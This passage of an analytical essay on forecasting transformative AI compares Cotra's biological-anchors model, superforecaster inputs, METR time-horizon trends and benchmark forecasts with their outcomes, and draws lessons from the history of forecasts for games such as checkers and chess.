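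Cotra moved her median forecast from 2050 to 2040 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). She had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, but by the calculation above, that shifts the forecast by only 2.5 years. The first change she listed was a lower bar for TAI. She had been imagining a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can, and now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting AI could soon automate the rest. The lower bar also made shorter horizons more plausible. Much of the ten-year revision therefore came from redefining the milestone, which makes it harder to judge how wrong the 2020 forecast was.

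In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters (experienced forecasters with good records) predicted some of the inputs to Cotra's model. Putting their median answers into the model moves its date much later, to about 2090, according to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*. The largest cause was spending, which they expected to double only every 8.4 years.

### Counting, guessing and extending a trend

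Cotra's estimates of the computation needed for transformative AI vary widely, as did guesses about the size of a checkers proof. Published figures for checkers spanned almost 12 orders of magnitude. Her medians span 13, and the full distribution spans more than 20, as *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out. The checkers team could at least count positions and calculate a best case, but nobody can do either for transformative AI.

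Uncertainty about a problem's size shifts the predicted date less when computing power grows faster. In checkers, with an 18-month doubling time, each order of magnitude shifted the date by five years, compared with 2.6 years at Cotra's growth rates and about one year at Epoch's. However, the more years of fast growth a forecast needs, the more likely growth is to slow before the predicted date.

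Forecasting hardware is the part of AI forecasting most like counting tablebase positions, because researchers can add up chips and buildings. According to Epoch AI, new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, while the capacity of the largest AI data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. At these rates, a tenfold increase takes about 30 months for new capacity and 23 months for the largest site. A forecaster can use such figures to predict when a training run of a given size will be possible, with perhaps a year or two of error, but predicting what the trained model will be able to do is much harder.

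METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures ability directly, so its trend is more like Levy's graph of chess ratings. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the length of task that a model completes half the time. This length is the model's time horizon, which is unrelated to Cotra's H. METR originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months. By early 2026 they were growing about tenfold a year, according to *METR Time Horizons*, which used METR's updated data. METR's report of November 2026 gives a doubling time of about 3.6 months, which is the same rate.

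A time horizon can replace computing power in the forecast formula. The best public models reached a horizon of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026.

| Task length | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | September 2027 | mid-2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | autumn 2028 | mid-2030 |

Like a rating trend, the trend in time horizons already includes the effects of hardware, algorithms and spending, so the forecaster does not have to estimate each separately. Its weakness is that nobody knows what time horizon would count as general AI, whereas Levy knew the world champion's rating. Astral Codex Ten reports a guess by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that AI would start to seriously speed up its own development when its time horizon reached somewhere between a few weeks and a few months.

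The measurements are also getting harder to make. Most of the tasks behind the original trend took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR had to add longer ones. The 27-hour figure comes from newer tasks than the one-hour figure, so the two are only roughly comparable. Most of the tasks are also ones that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* warns that progress may not have accelerated as much on work whose quality is harder to verify, because companies train models most easily where they can score the answers automatically. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* notes that people nevertheless use the trend to suggest that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work.

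### Scoring recent forecasts

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's benchmark of research-level mathematics problems, went from nearly unsolved to nearly solved in 14 months. The best score was about 5% at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026, QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, it increased about 16-fold over that period, or four doublings.

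Even with a perfect forecast of computing power, a forecaster would have needed to know how many doublings separated 5% from 98% to predict this result. A single score at launch can't show how much scores rise with each doubling. Percentages are also hard to extrapolate because they often rise slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near the top.

Other benchmarks and inputs also have forecasts with dates that can be compared with results. The table includes one from *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It also includes one from the 2016 survey of machine learning researchers, which Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later graded.

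| Made | Forecast | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | AI does phone banking as well as people by 2022 (survey median) | not achieved when Asterisk graded it | early |
| 2020 | Algorithms improve 30% a year (Cotra) | about 200% a year | too slow |
| 2022 | Largest training run by the end of 2024 costs $35 million (superforecasters) | Epoch's estimate was already higher in 2023 | too low |
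| 2025 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 (*AI 2027*) | not reached in time | early |
| 2025 | 27-hour tasks in December 2027 (extending METR's seven-month trend from March 2025) | November 2026 | 13 months late |
| 2026 | Growth in time horizons slows in 2026 or 2027 (*METR Time Horizons*) | no slowdown by November 2026 | open |

The forecast of 27-hour tasks is a reconstruction from METR's published trend, not a date METR gave. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* found that progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, whereas METR's older trend turned out too slow. This is partly because the scenario had already assumed an acceleration. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks, began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024. At about that time, companies turned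 to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

As ratios, these errors are similar to the error in Levy's chess graph, where the actual wait was 1.4 times the predicted one. At 65% of the predicted pace, events in *AI 2027* would take 1.5 times as long as they do in the scenario. Reaching a time horizon of 27 hours took 0.6 times as long as the seven-month trend implied.

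### Whether games are a fair comparison

The case for applying the game record to AI is that AI forecasters have already made the same mistakes. Cotra's largest error was about algorithms, which were also the most common identifiable cause of error in the dated forecasts for games and factoring. The superforecasters misjudged spending, as many people did before IBM paid for Deep Blue. Cotra's 2022 revision changed the milestone, just as people did when they argued about whether checkers was "solved".

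Games have fixed rules and exact targets, while "general intelligence" has neither, so AI forecasts are likely to have larger errors than the game forecasts did. The superforecasters' answers depended heavily on definitions. They gave AGI a 13% chance by 2070, but gave TAI, defined as world output growing more than 15% in a year, only 3.75%. The wording of the question also mattered. About 26% of them put the chance of AGI by 2070 at half or more, yet about 38% agreed that it would arrive by the end of 2072, a gap that the two extra years can hardly explain. AI forecasts with narrower targets, such as a score on a fixed test, avoid much of this problem, but they are less informative about general ability.

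A more serious difficulty is that the amount of computation required may not be a meaningful quantity. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that a brain's computation tells us little about what a very different machine would need, and that a new method could make the whole calculation irrelevant. *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* answers that much of this criticism targets assumptions about how transformative AI will be developed that the Biological Anchors report explicitly does not make. On this view, training one enormous model is a crude but possible route, so the estimated date for that route is a rough upper limit on when transformative AI will arrive, and a more efficient method would only bring it sooner.

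That defence works only if the enormous model would be enough. Astral Codex Ten adds that the extreme estimates largely cancel out, and that keeping only the brain-like model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that a sensible average is not reassuring if the same process also produced absurd estimates, such as one based mostly on nematodes. The reply is more convincing on this point, because a stable average shows that the calculation is insensitive to the extreme estimates, but the middle estimate could still be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

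Forecasts based on computing power can also move in the wrong direction when training becomes more efficient. In 2022 researchers found that developers could train better models with the same computing power by using more data and fewer parameters. Cotra's method sets the number of parameters by comparison with the brain, so this finding raises the data requirement and makes the forecast date later. Commenters on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* objected that a way to reach a given ability with less computing power should make the date earlier. They were right if the goal is a level of performance, as it is for TAI. Andy Jones avoided this problem in Hex by measuring the training needed to reach a given strength.

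Reasoning models complicate the estimate further, because they use more computation each time they answer. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* argues that these models changed the relation between training and ability that Cotra relied on. It estimates that GPT-5's training used at most about ten times as much computation as GPT-4's, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times as much as the one before. A commenter replied that long answers soon cost more than hiring a person, so they can't replace larger training runs for long. Jones found that extra training could replace search during play in Hex, which suggests that forecasters should count the computation used in both training and answering.

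Spending on AI also responds to progress, which a fixed trend in hardware prices leaves out. Cotra made this point in 2022, when she suggested modelling how much research each level of investment produces. But IBM's spending on chess responded to progress too. AI companies' spending also cannot outgrow their income indefinitely. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were on track, by the third quarter of 2026, to be spending more on equipment and buildings than their operations brought in. They can borrow to cover the difference, or their revenue may catch up.

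If spending and the length of training runs stopped growing, effective compute would grow only through falling prices and better algorithms. With Cotra's price trend and threefold yearly gains from algorithms, it would grow about fourfold a year, so a tenfold increase would take 1.7 years instead of one. Algorithmic progress would probably slow too, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Forecasts that depend on many more years of 10.7-fold annual growth are therefore likely to be too early unless something else speeds up.

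AI's own contribution to research is the best candidate. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson added this effect to Cotra's model, which moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. Rerunning Davidson's model with Epoch's growth rates gives 2030. The games offer almost no evidence about the strength of this effect, because chess and Go programs did not do the research that produced their successors. The history of factoring offers slightly more evidence, since AI's help with software led to a record in 2026, while the theoretical limits it helped to prove changed nothing in practice. A forecaster should therefore look for measured reductions in training costs.

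Forecasts over one or two years depend less on this. METR's current trend reaches month-long tasks in September 2027, about ten months after its November 2026 report. If the actual wait is between 0.6 and 1.5 times the predicted length, as in the three comparisons above, the date falls between May 2027 and January 2028. Three cases are too few for a reliable range, but the forecast has a measured starting point and a defined target, and the result will be known soon.
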